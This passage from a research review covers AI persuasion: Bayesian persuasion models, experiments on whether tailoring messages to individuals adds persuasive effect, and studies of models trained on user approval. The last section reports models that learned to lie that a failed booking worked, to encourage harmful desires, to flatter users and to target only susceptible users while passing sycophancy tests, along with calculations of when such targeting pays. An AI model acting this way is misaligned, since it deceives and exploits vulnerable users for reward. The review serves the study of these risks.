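The same method can measure how much a persuader gains by knowing the listener. Suppose half of all judges convict when they put the probability of guilt at 0.5 or higher, and the other half require 0.75 because they consider convicting an innocent person three times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

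A prosecutor who can't tell lenient judges from strict ones has to choose one test for both. A test designed for strict judges incriminates 0.3 ÷ 0.75 = 40% of defendants, and every judge convicts on it. A test designed for lenient judges incriminates 60% of defendants, but only half of the judges convict on it, so the conviction rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Any mixture of the two tests gives a conviction rate in between, so the highest rate the prosecutor can achieve is 40%.

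A prosecutor who knows each judge's threshold can use a different test for each. Lenient judges then convict 60% of the time and strict ones 40%. Having this user model raises the average conviction rate from 40% to 50%, which is a quarter more convictions.

Lenient judges are worse off when the prosecutor can identify them. When the prosecutor can't, they see the more careful test, which incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 10 innocent ones in every hundred, and they reach the right verdict 90% of the time. When the prosecutor can, their accuracy drops to 70%. Strict judges see the more careful test either way. They gain nothing from it, since by their standards 10 wrongful convictions are as bad as the 30 wrongful acquittals they would have made without evidence.

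The value of the user model depends on how much listeners differ. If strict judges convicted at 0.55 instead of 0.75, knowing which judges were strict would add less than 3 percentage points to the average conviction rate. The value also depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the prosecutor guesses each judge's type correctly with probability q. Using the sloppy test on a judge who seems lenient succeeds with probability 0.6 × q, which beats the safe test's 0.4 only if q is above two thirds. A less accurate guess doesn't help, and one that is right 80% of the time raises the average conviction rate only from 0.40 to 0.44. That accuracy is hard to reach for traits such as personality, which systems infer poorly from ordinary chats.

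Experience with other listeners can partly replace a model of the individual. A prosecutor who can't tell which judges are lenient might still learn from past cases that more than two thirds of them are, and switch to the sloppy test for everyone. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies how to learn to persuade listeners who have private information.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that listeners can't reveal anything about themselves before the persuader chooses the evidence, but users constantly tell AI assistants about themselves. For example, a user who writes that they have almost decided on the electric car shows a biased assistant how little evidence it would take to convince them. The user might get a more careful answer by claiming to be hard to convince.

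### Listeners who don't know how the evidence was chosen

The 60% limit depends on judges knowing what kind of investigation the prosecutor ran. If they wrongly believe that every investigation is fully revealing, the prosecutor can use a test that incriminates everyone. The conviction rate then rises to 100%, and judges are right only 30% of the time. In this example, hiding the kind of investigation raises the conviction rate by 40 points, four times the gain from a perfect user model. This case is extreme, since judges would presumably notice that nobody was ever cleared.

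Kamenica and Gentzkow give real examples where the listener does know the policy. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favors the accused, and medical researchers must register clinical trials in advance to publish in major journals. The model also gives an upper bound when listeners reason correctly, because a persuader who can't commit to a policy gains no more than one who can. If the judge knows which investigation took place and can verify whatever the prosecutor reports, the prosecutor gains nothing from being allowed to withhold results, because a rational judge treats a missing result as unfavorable.

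People are less suspicious than this. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reviews earlier laboratory experiments on disclosure, in which listeners were too optimistic about information that others withheld. The car buyer who never asks what the answer left out is making the same mistake.

It is debatable whether an assistant's users know its policy. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats the release of a model with fixed weights as a commitment to a policy, which users can observe indirectly through the product's past answers to them and to others. But users can't read the policy from the weights, and few have seen enough answers to notice a slant. Developers also replace models often. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) drops the commitment and instead has the persuading model describe during the conversation what type of source it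 is, so the listener can interpret its evidence accordingly. This protects the listener only if the description is true.

### How people behave in the game

Wu and Ye tested the theory on 197 students at the University of Arizona, using a box with three red balls and seven blue ones. In the simpler version, one student (the sender) earned money if another (the receiver) guessed that a randomly drawn ball was red, and the receiver earned money for guessing correctly. The sender could choose a perfect detector, no detector, or a noisy one that always reported red balls correctly but reported 20% of blue balls as red. The receiver saw which option the sender chose and what any detector reported.

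The noisy detector reads "red" 44% of the time, and 68% of those readings are right, so a rational receiver should follow them. Senders chose this detector 66% of the time, and receivers followed its red readings 86% of the time. These results are close to what the theory predicts, and nothing about the evidence policy was hidden.

Other experiments that Wu and Ye describe match the theory less closely. In one, receivers' choices shifted gradually with the strength of the evidence instead of switching at a threshold. In another, when senders gave little information, receivers seemed to punish them by ignoring their suggestions. A persuader who gave such listeners barely enough evidence would often fail, so in the original problem the prosecutor would probably win convictions in fewer than 60% of cases if the judge were an ordinary person who knew the policy.

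### A second persuader

Wu and Ye also ran a version with a rival sender, who earned money if the receiver guessed blue. The rival could respond after seeing the first sender's detector and its reading. Without a rival, the noisy detector should lead to a red guess 44% of the time and the perfect one 30%. If the rival responds as well as possible, the rate for the noisy detector should fall to 24%, while the rate for the perfect one should stay at 30%. The first sender should therefore switch to the perfect detector, which reveals everything.

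In the experiment, receivers' share of correct guesses rose from 86% to 93%. The first senders used the noisy detector less often than before, but it remained their most common choice. Rivals and receivers made enough mistakes that the noisy detector paid about as well as the perfect one. Nearly three quarters of the extra information came from the rival's own evidence, and about a quarter came from the first sender being more open. This suggests that a second opinion helps a user mainly by adding information, and may not make the first adviser much more forthcoming.

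Collina and colleagues extend the theory to a user who consults several AI systems, none of which fully shares the user's goals. Their example is a doctor using diagnostic models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model favors good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company takes part, these biases cancel out, and the average of the models' goals matches the doctor's.

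Under this condition, the doctor does as well as with one perfectly aligned model, provided that such a model could teach the doctor which treatment is best. The proof assumes an equilibrium, where no company would gain by changing its own model. If any one company switched to a model that was fully helpful to the doctor, the doctor would learn the best treatment. No company would gain from this switch, so the average of their goals wouldn't rise either. That average is the doctor's own goal, so the doctor must already have been doing as well as possible. If the average differs from the doctor's goal by up to ε, the doctor loses at most 2ε.

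The guarantee depends on the assistants' biases pointing in different directions. If every assistant favors keeping the user in conversation, no weighted average of their goals will match those of a user who wants a quick answer. The theorem also assumes that the user reasons perfectly and knows how each assistant behaves. A second result by Collina and colleagues allows for a user who sometimes makes mistakes, and a third covers someone who tries several assistants and then uses only the best one. The third is closer to how people choose a subscription, although it requires them to judge how much each assistant really helped.

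Economic models differ on how much competition helps in general. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), persuaders competing for the same customer each reveal more as rivals join, and reveal everything in the limit of infinitely many rivals. But Wu and Ye note that other economists have constructed cases in which adding a persuader reduces the information revealed. A second assistant would help the car buyer if it mentioned the problem of charging on the street, but would be little use if similar training had led it to omit that problem too.

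### Language models in persuasion games

Tests of language models in these games mostly use other models as listeners. Cheng and You had models try to shift the stance of Llama 3.1 8B on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1 moved it by 0.23 points in one round and by 1.27 over three rounds. GPT-4o moved it by 0.06 and 0.62, and a second copy of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.04 and 0.42. Stronger models therefore gained more from being able to adapt to the listener's responses. Reinforcement learning raised a 3-billion-parameter model's three-round result from 0.21 to 0.38.

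The choice of listener mattered even more in the single-round test, where DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral 7B by 1.48 points, over six times as far as it moved Llama. Results from simulated listeners like these are a poor guide to effects on people. Cheng and You also found that larger models' messages became more varied as a conversation went on, which they interpret as the models adapting what information they disclose. The variety could equally come from a model having more to write about.

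Simulated listeners may also be too rational. One prompt in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tells a model to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose the best action, which fits the theory's listener better than it fits a person.

*Information Bargaining* (2025) first tested five models on 62 versions of the game with known solutions, and only o3 and DeepSeek-R1 came close enough to the right answers. Further tests with these two suggested that the persuader's advantage comes partly from moving first, not just from having private information. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly point out that if judges could commit in advance to acquit unless guilt was certain, a prosecutor could do no better than an investigation that fully reveals whether the defendant is guilty. But judges would find it hard to keep to that rule when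 the evidence makes guilt 80% likely. A user could try something similar by refusing to buy anything until the assistant has set out the case against it.

### When the gap helps the user

A large understanding gap is also the reason to consult an assistant, since someone who already knew everything it did would learn nothing from it. A rational listener who knows the evidence policy can't expect to lose from advice, because they can always ignore it. In the quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, the same model informed people or misled them depending on which answers it was told to argue for.

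Persuaders whose goals are close enough to the listener's may choose to reveal everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow show this with the example of a lobbyist who can pay for a study to influence a politician. The lobbyist does best to fund a fully revealing study if the policy they want shifts with the facts more than half as much as the policy that is best for society, and to fund no study if it shifts less than half as much.

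Even a misaligned assistant may leave the user better informed, within limits. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a user who guesses the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and an AI that has the answers and gives advice to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. The advice can raise the number of correct guesses to at most 1.5 times what the user would get alone, and it can close at most half the gap to a perfect score. A user who would get seven out of ten alone could therefore average at most 8.5.

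If the answers are independent, the user gains nothing, because the AI can treat each question as the prosecutor treats a case. When the answers are related, a slanted hint about one may reveal something about another, and the user can benefit. Yachbes and Tardos found a six-question example where the gain is about 26%.

An assistant can also narrow the gap directly by teaching the user about the subject, showing what it has stored about them, and explaining how to check its answers. The car buyer could ask what would make the electric car a bad choice for someone in a third-floor apartment. An honest assistant would bring up charging, and the buyer could then ask a neighbor who owns an electric car how they charge it.

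## Whether tailoring to the individual adds persuasive effect

Experiments with real people have mostly found that tailoring a message to the individual adds little persuasive effect, although in theory a persuader who knows how listeners differ can do better than one who treats them all alike. Several of the larger reported gains come from comparing the tailored message with a weak alternative.

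The gain from personalization is how much more persuasive a tailored message is than the best generic message, the single message that works best when sent to everyone. A persuader who knew nothing about individuals would send that generic message, so the difference measures how much the personal information adds.

### Choosing the comparison

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, show how much the measured effect of tailoring depends on what the tailored message is compared with. They had GPT-4 write short messages on four political issues for American participants. Some people read a message tailored to one to nine of their own traits, such as age and party. Others read a generic message, or one tailored to traits they did not have. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

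| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Mismatched | Tailored minus generic | Tailored minus mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 | +1.65 | −0.01 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 | −4.65 | +3.08 |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 | −2.75 | +4.66 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 | −0.66 | +0.27 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 | −1.37 | +1.71 |

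On average, tailored messages appeared modestly more persuasive than mismatched ones and modestly less persuasive than generic ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. On NATO, both differences were significant, so whether tailoring clearly helped or clearly hurt depends on which comparison is used. A mismatched message can put people off, as when an atheist receives an argument addressed to churchgoers. Comparing tailored messages with mismatched ones therefore gives tailoring credit for avoiding a problem that generic messages don't have.

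Much of the evidence for tailoring to personality comes from studies that don't compare tailored messages with untailored ones. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) report four sets of studies, the first three of which compared messages written for different kinds of people. For example, extraverts tended to prefer an iPhone ad that GPT-3 had written for extraverts over one it had written for introverts, but they might have liked an ordinary iPhone ad just as much. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the effect comes from matched messages doing well and how much from mismatched ones doing badly.

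Their fourth study did include generic ads. ChatGPT wrote ads for each of 297 people based on their most distinctive personality trait, as measured in earlier tests. People who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. The difference was not significant for Nike sneakers.

The generic ads were a weak baseline, however. The researchers generated them with a one-line prompt and assigned one of five at random instead of testing which worked best. In the paper's examples, the generic Rome ad has about 70 words and the tailored ones have 94 to 121, so some of the gain may come from longer and more vivid writing.

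Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) estimate in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that matching political ads to personality would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They compare this with an ad that has a typical degree of mismatch, so this figure too may overstate the gain over a good generic ad.

### Tailored conversations

The most precise estimate comes from the 2025 conversation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested three ways of personalizing. The simplest put the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it into the model's prompt. The second fine-tuned models on conversations labeled with this information and nine facts about each person's demographics and politics. The third gave the same data to the reward model that chose between candidate replies. Together, the three methods added 0.43 percentage points (95% interval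 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point in any experiment. The information prompt, which used no personal data, added more than five times as much.

The model without personal data could still tailor its replies to what the participant wrote. The 0.43 points therefore measure the added effect of knowing things about people before they bring them up, which memory also allows an assistant to do.

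A smaller experiment seemed at first to show a much larger gain. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on topics such as school uniforms. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human without it. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

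Both figures compare GPT-4 with humans, so the gain from personalization is the ratio between them, 1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.49, or 49% higher odds. Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (September 2026) gives a P value of 0.07 for this difference, with an interval from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. The original article had reported the difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. With only about 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 conditions, the results are compatible with no gain or a very large one.

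There are other reasons for caution. GPT-4's arguments had much the same linguistic features with and without the personal data. The personalized prompt also told GPT-4 to write arguments more likely to convince the opponent, which might help even without the data. The GPT-4 study was the only one of the seven in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues to test personalization, so pooling earlier research does not establish whether personalization adds persuasive effect.

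### Donations, advertisements and climate policy

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured behavior. Participants read six social media posts for cancer charities and could divide a bonus of only ten cents between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 or human writers had tailored some posts to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Other posts were generic or tailored to a different kind of reader.

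In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus each and generic posts 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Because all six posts competed for the same bonus, a tailored post could gain by taking money from another charity. The researchers had also reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment, so the new result may be partly due to the new human writers, who were addressing people like themselves, or to chance. Readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7).

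*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written ads with human-written ones, rather than tailored ads with generic ones. In the first study, both the AI and the humans wrote for a personality trait, and people chose the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, which was not significantly more than half. In the second, both used broad appeals such as authority or scarcity, and people chose the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. The second study also used images, so the two results are hard to compare, but they give no sign that AI is especially good at tailoring.

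Tailoring may be more useful for turning people against something than for winning their support. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) broke a British climate message into parts, such as tax incentives or an emphasis on energy security, and used survey data to predict which parts each person would like. The best single message raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52% and clearly outperformed the tailored ones, except among people who already favored climate action. But messages made of parts that a person was predicted to dislike lowered support more than well-matched messages raised it. An opponent of a policy could therefore gain by showing each voter the features that voter is likely to dislike most.

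### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

An assistant connected to a watch or headset could adapt to signals that users don't know they are sending. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people talk in virtual reality with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements than when it didn't. Across all the conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position when it had the measurements.

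A shift of 0.57 on a scale from 1 to 7 equals 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is over twenty times the average gain from personal data in the 2025 study. The interval is wide, from about 1 to 18 points, as expected with 24 people.

A more serious problem is that when Wei and colleagues withheld the heart-rate signals in the control condition, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's emotional state and choose a suitable tone. With both, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which might have been more persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with another participant's heart rate would show whether the signals themselves mattered.

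### How far people have to differ

Tailoring can help only if different messages work best for different people. Suppose a campaign for electric car subsidies has one message about running costs, another about clean air, and an audience of two groups. If the same message works best for both groups, the campaign can send it to everyone and would gain nothing by tailoring.

| | Effect on group 1 (pp) | Effect on group 2 (pp) | Average (pp) |
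|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs for everyone | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Clean air for everyone | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Better message for each group | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Worse message for each group | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best generic message is the one about running costs, with an average effect of 8 points. Perfect tailoring achieves 9.5, so it gains 1.5 points. Comparing it with the mismatched messages would give 3.5 points, more than twice the real gain. With two messages, the largest possible gain is

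share of people who respond better to the other message × how much better they respond

which here is 0.5 × (9 − 6) = 1.5. No amount of personal data can raise it further unless the persuader also finds better messages.

Tailoring adds nothing if the same message works best for everyone, even when some people are much easier to persuade than others. Suppose the running-costs message moved group 1 by 12 points and group 2 by 2, while the clean-air message moved them by 8 and 1. Group 1 would be far easier to persuade, but the campaign should still send both groups the running-costs message. A user model that predicted only how persuadable each person was would help the campaign decide whom to contact, but not what to tell them.

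Putting people in the wrong group quickly reduces the gain. In the original example, sending the clean-air message to someone in group 2 gains 3 points, but sending it to someone in group 1 loses 4. If the campaign identifies each person's group correctly 75% of the time, it gains 0.5 × (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4), or about 0.6 points. At 60% accuracy, it gains 0.1 points.

A long message can also make both arguments. If a combined message moved each group nearly as much as its favorite argument alone, tailoring would add almost nothing. This may partly explain the small gains from tailoring in conversation, since a model that makes dozens of claims will probably include some that matter to almost anyone.

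Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, used real video ads to estimate how much tailoring adds over showing everyone the single best ad. They first showed ads about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 Americans, and trained a statistical model to predict which ad would work best on which people. They then gave more than 5,000 others either the ad the model picked for them, the ad that had worked best overall, a random ad or no ad.

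Choosing ads by one trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. Using more traits, up to four, added nothing. The gain varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

This result is closer to the 0.43 points in the conversation study than it looks, because if the best ad moved opinion by 2 points, 70% more would be 1.4 points. Tappin and colleagues' system also had an advantage over GPT-4, because it had data on how thousands of people had responded to each ad. GPT-4 had to guess what would persuade, say, a middle-aged Republican.

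### People who respond alike, or data that is too thin

One explanation for the small gains is that the same arguments work best on nearly everyone. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) points out in *Does Microtargeting Work?* that political science research consistently finds small and uniform effects from political ads. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found effects of 2.5 to 4 points for AI-written messages and conversations, but no evidence that tailored messages persuaded more than a single generic one.

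The other explanation is that the persuaders knew too little about the people they were trying to persuade. In an exchange of letters, Teeny and Matz argued that they would expect a null result from tailoring to simple demographics, which reveal much less than a psychological profile. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, replied that traits such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain data on them. They agreed that richer data might make tailoring more persuasive.

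A model may also misuse the data it has. In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2024), Hackenburg said that even leading models could not always reproduce the range of opinions within narrow demographic groups. A model that treats everyone in a group as typical of that group will tailor its messages to a stereotype instead of the individual.

The evidence so far favors the first explanation for political issues. In the GPT-4 experiment, each additional trait was associated with a non-significant 0.13-point increase in persuasion, and messages tailored to nine traits did no better than those tailored to one. Adding demographic traits may be a poor test of richer data, since the traits overlap so much. The 2025 study is a better test because its models had each participant's own explanation of their view, which is about as relevant as personal information gets. Tailoring still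 added less than a point.

Tailoring may matter more for personal decisions. Whether an electric car suits someone depends on where they park, how far they drive and what they can afford, so the best argument differs from buyer to buyer. The difference between the Rome trip and the sneakers is consistent with this, since a trip offers many more activities to choose from, but one pair of products is weak evidence. Most of the large experiments have been about politics, while people ask assistants about all kinds of personal decisions.

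If tailoring adds little because people respond alike, the gain should stay small however much an assistant remembers about the user, and its persuasive effect will grow mainly through better arguments for everyone. If the reason is that there has been too little data about each person, the gain should grow as the assistant collects notes over months on the user's goals, worries and circumstances.

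None of these experiments gave a persuader access to months of someone's conversations. The closest is *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), which followed people through a series of messages, some tailored to their personality. Tailoring a message had no detectable association with how people rated it. But people who received a larger share of tailored messages were more likely to feel that the messages were personalized. That feeling might build trust over time, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

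For a better test, researchers would recruit people who have used an assistant for at least six months and will share its memory. They would randomly assign each person to a persuader with no personal data, one with basic demographics or one with the full memory. All three persuaders would have the same instructions to adapt to the user and the same length limit, and the topics would include personal decisions as well as political issues. If final ratings still had a standard deviation of 20 points after accounting for the first ratings, the study would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain. For a gain of 0.43 points, it would need about 34,000 in each group.

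If the full memory produced a clear gain over demographics, too little data about each person would better explain the earlier results. If it didn't, the model might have failed to use the memory. To check, researchers could show each participant several kinds of appeal on many topics and see whether the kind that worked best for someone on half of the topics also worked best for them on the other half. This would show whether people have a stable susceptibility to these appeals for an assistant to learn. If they do, a better model might find and exploit it.

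## Influence that arises from training on user approval

A model can learn to influence its users even if nobody trains it to persuade. Developers often reward models for replies that people like, and a model can earn more of that reward by writing better replies or by changing people so that they like its replies more. For example, an assistant that gets a thumbs-up whenever a car buyer is pleased could find a more suitable car. It could also convince the buyer that charging an electric car on the street is no trouble, or that impressing the neighbors matters more than cost. Training reinforces both approaches because they earn the same thumbs-up.

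### Rewards that the system itself can change

The usual mathematics of this kind of training assumes that what a person wants stays fixed. At each step the system acts, and an unchanging reward function scores the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the system's actions affect it. If the person judges each action a by the standards they hold at the time, then, leaving out other features of the situation,

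total reward = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

Because a₀ affects θ₁, the system can raise its later rewards by changing the judge. In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one earns −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that earns 100. If doing nothing earns 0, n rounds of conspiracy theories earn

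−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

which is positive from the third round on. After ten rounds the system has earned 800, although by Bob's original standards the total would be −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward is higher after changing the person than it could be without changing them, a system that plans far enough ahead gets the most reward by changing them.

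Planning less far ahead removes that incentive but can create others. Clickbait brings the highest reward for a single recommendation but reduces later rewards because users stop trusting the recommendations, so only a short-sighted system would choose it. Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system scored this way will try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either leaves room for undesirable influence or is far too cautious. The most cautious objective allows only behavior that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as having no system, so in Bob's case the system does nothing.

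One difficulty is that corruption and education can produce the same rewards. Bob's rewards could be no different if the system offered him piano practice, which he hated at first and came to love.

These results describe what would earn the most reward, which is not necessarily what training finds.

### Training on simulated users

The best-known test of what training finds dates from 2024. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. They had it talk with simulated users, played by other language models, and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations that those users rated best and worst. There were four settings:

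| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To lie that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
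| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users respond well to honest advice. Only a minority were "gameable," meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. With so few targets, its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

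Two attempts to prevent the behavior only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's test scores. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying and began to nudge users away from booking at all, which is harder to spot.

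The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen with real people. The researchers decided which users were gameable and what those users would reward. They also made the two groups easy to tell apart by giving the model background information that suggested the gameable users were gullible or dependent and the others were independent. The targeting persisted when they removed the hints of gullibility, but the two groups' backgrounds still differed somewhat, and the model could use that difference.

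The study also did not test the mechanism in Bob's example. Its conversations lasted one or two turns, and the model mostly learned to satisfy wishes that users already had. Changing what a user wants and being rewarded for it later takes more steps. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than the short version did.

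### When a better user model makes manipulation pay

Targeting manipulation at susceptible users depends on the model's ability to recognize them. Suppose that an honest reply earns an approval score of 0.7 from everyone, while a manipulative one earns 1.0 from the susceptible 2% and 0.2 from the rest, who see through it.

| What the model does | Susceptible 2% | Other 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
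| Is honest with everyone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.700 |
| Manipulates everyone | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.216 |
| Manipulates only the susceptible | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.706 |
| Also manipulates 1% of the others by mistake | 1.0 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Also manipulates 3% of the others by mistake | 1.0 | 0.685 | 0.691 |

Among 1,000 users, 20 are susceptible. A model that manipulates all 20 scores 20 × 0.3 = 6 points more than an honest model. It loses 0.5 points for each of the other 980 users it manipulates by mistake, so 12 mistakes cancel the gain. Even a model that recognizes every susceptible user therefore outscores an honest one only if it misclassifies fewer than 12 of the other 980, or about 1.2%.

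Manipulating a user raises expected reward if the model's estimated probability that the user is susceptible exceeds 62.5%, the point where expected gain equals expected loss (0.625 × 0.3 = 0.375 × 0.5). The starting odds are only 1 to 49, so reaching 62.5% requires evidence that is about 82 times as likely to come from a susceptible user as from anyone else. One short message will rarely provide that, but months of saved conversations might. A better user model can therefore make manipulation increase expected reward even if persuasive skill stays the same.

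The 1.2% depends on how much the other users dislike the manipulative reply. If they rated it 0.6 instead of 0.2, the model could misclassify about 6% of them and still gain approval overall. If they liked it as much as the honest reply, the model would not need a user model. So targeting matters most for blatant manipulation, whereas mild flattery can raise approval even if the model treats everyone alike.

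Training may reinforce manipulation even if it raises average approval by only 0.006, because training doesn't always work from averages. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) note in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that each round of Williams and colleagues' training sampled 160 conversations and kept only the 10 best and 10 worst. If 2% of users are susceptible, about three of the 160 conversations would involve one. If manipulation earns top ratings from these users, their conversations will probably be among the 10 that the model learns to copy.

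Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether larger models are more prone to this targeting by training 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on versions of three of the four settings. In the political and advice settings, where the model had to infer from a user's writing style whether they were gameable, larger models exploited gameable users more (rank correlations with size of 0.72 and 0.81). For example of the targeting itself, a trained Llama model encouraged an aspiring fashion model who wanted to smoke to stay thin, but suggested healthier ways to relax to a cautious new parent.

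In the therapy setting, where the instructions cast the model as a therapist and explicitly described the user's vulnerability, the correlation was reversed, at −0.84. Further experiments suggested that larger models are more careful when the danger is explicit and better at exploiting hints when it isn't. The protection came from safety training rather than size, since two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did.

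This supports the link between user modeling and manipulation, but under much easier conditions than in the 2% example. The users in these experiments were again simulated, and half of them were gameable. With that share, the model in the example could misclassify up to 60% of the other users and still gain overall.

### What training on real approval has done

Meta has trained a model directly on the approval of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict whether a reply from the company's chatbot would get a heart emoji, as about one in a thousand did. For training, they combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more hearts than the baseline.

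That version also scored 16% lower for helpfulness. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model started saying goodbye more often, sometimes repeatedly. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. This confirms that training on real approval can teach a model to increase the approval signal instead of serving the user. But saying goodbye is far from manipulation, and the study didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs or wants had changed.

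A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It isn't evidence of targeting either, although OpenAI had seen cases in which memory of the user made sycophancy worse.

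Users sometimes approve of replies that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or in which the user handed over personal decisions, got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But users who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it gave lower ratings. Approval is therefore least reliable when people don't notice the harm. The comparison can't show how the same users would have rated a better reply.

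The human judgments that developers more commonly train on seem to favor agreement only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of such judgments in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote between two replies, the more agreeable reply won 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time, with ties in the rest. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, the figures were 16% and 14%. Much of the preference for agreement was also reasonable, because the user was right.

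Knowledge of the user had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, so part of the effect comes from having any personal context rather than from fitting the reply to the individual. The users were invented personas, and the experiment didn't test whether approval training caused this behavior.

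Evidence from real users supports the 2024 finding that models trained on approval learn to seek it even when that harms users. None of these studies tested whether models also learn to single out susceptible people, which was the other part of the 2024 result.

### Other training signals and tests

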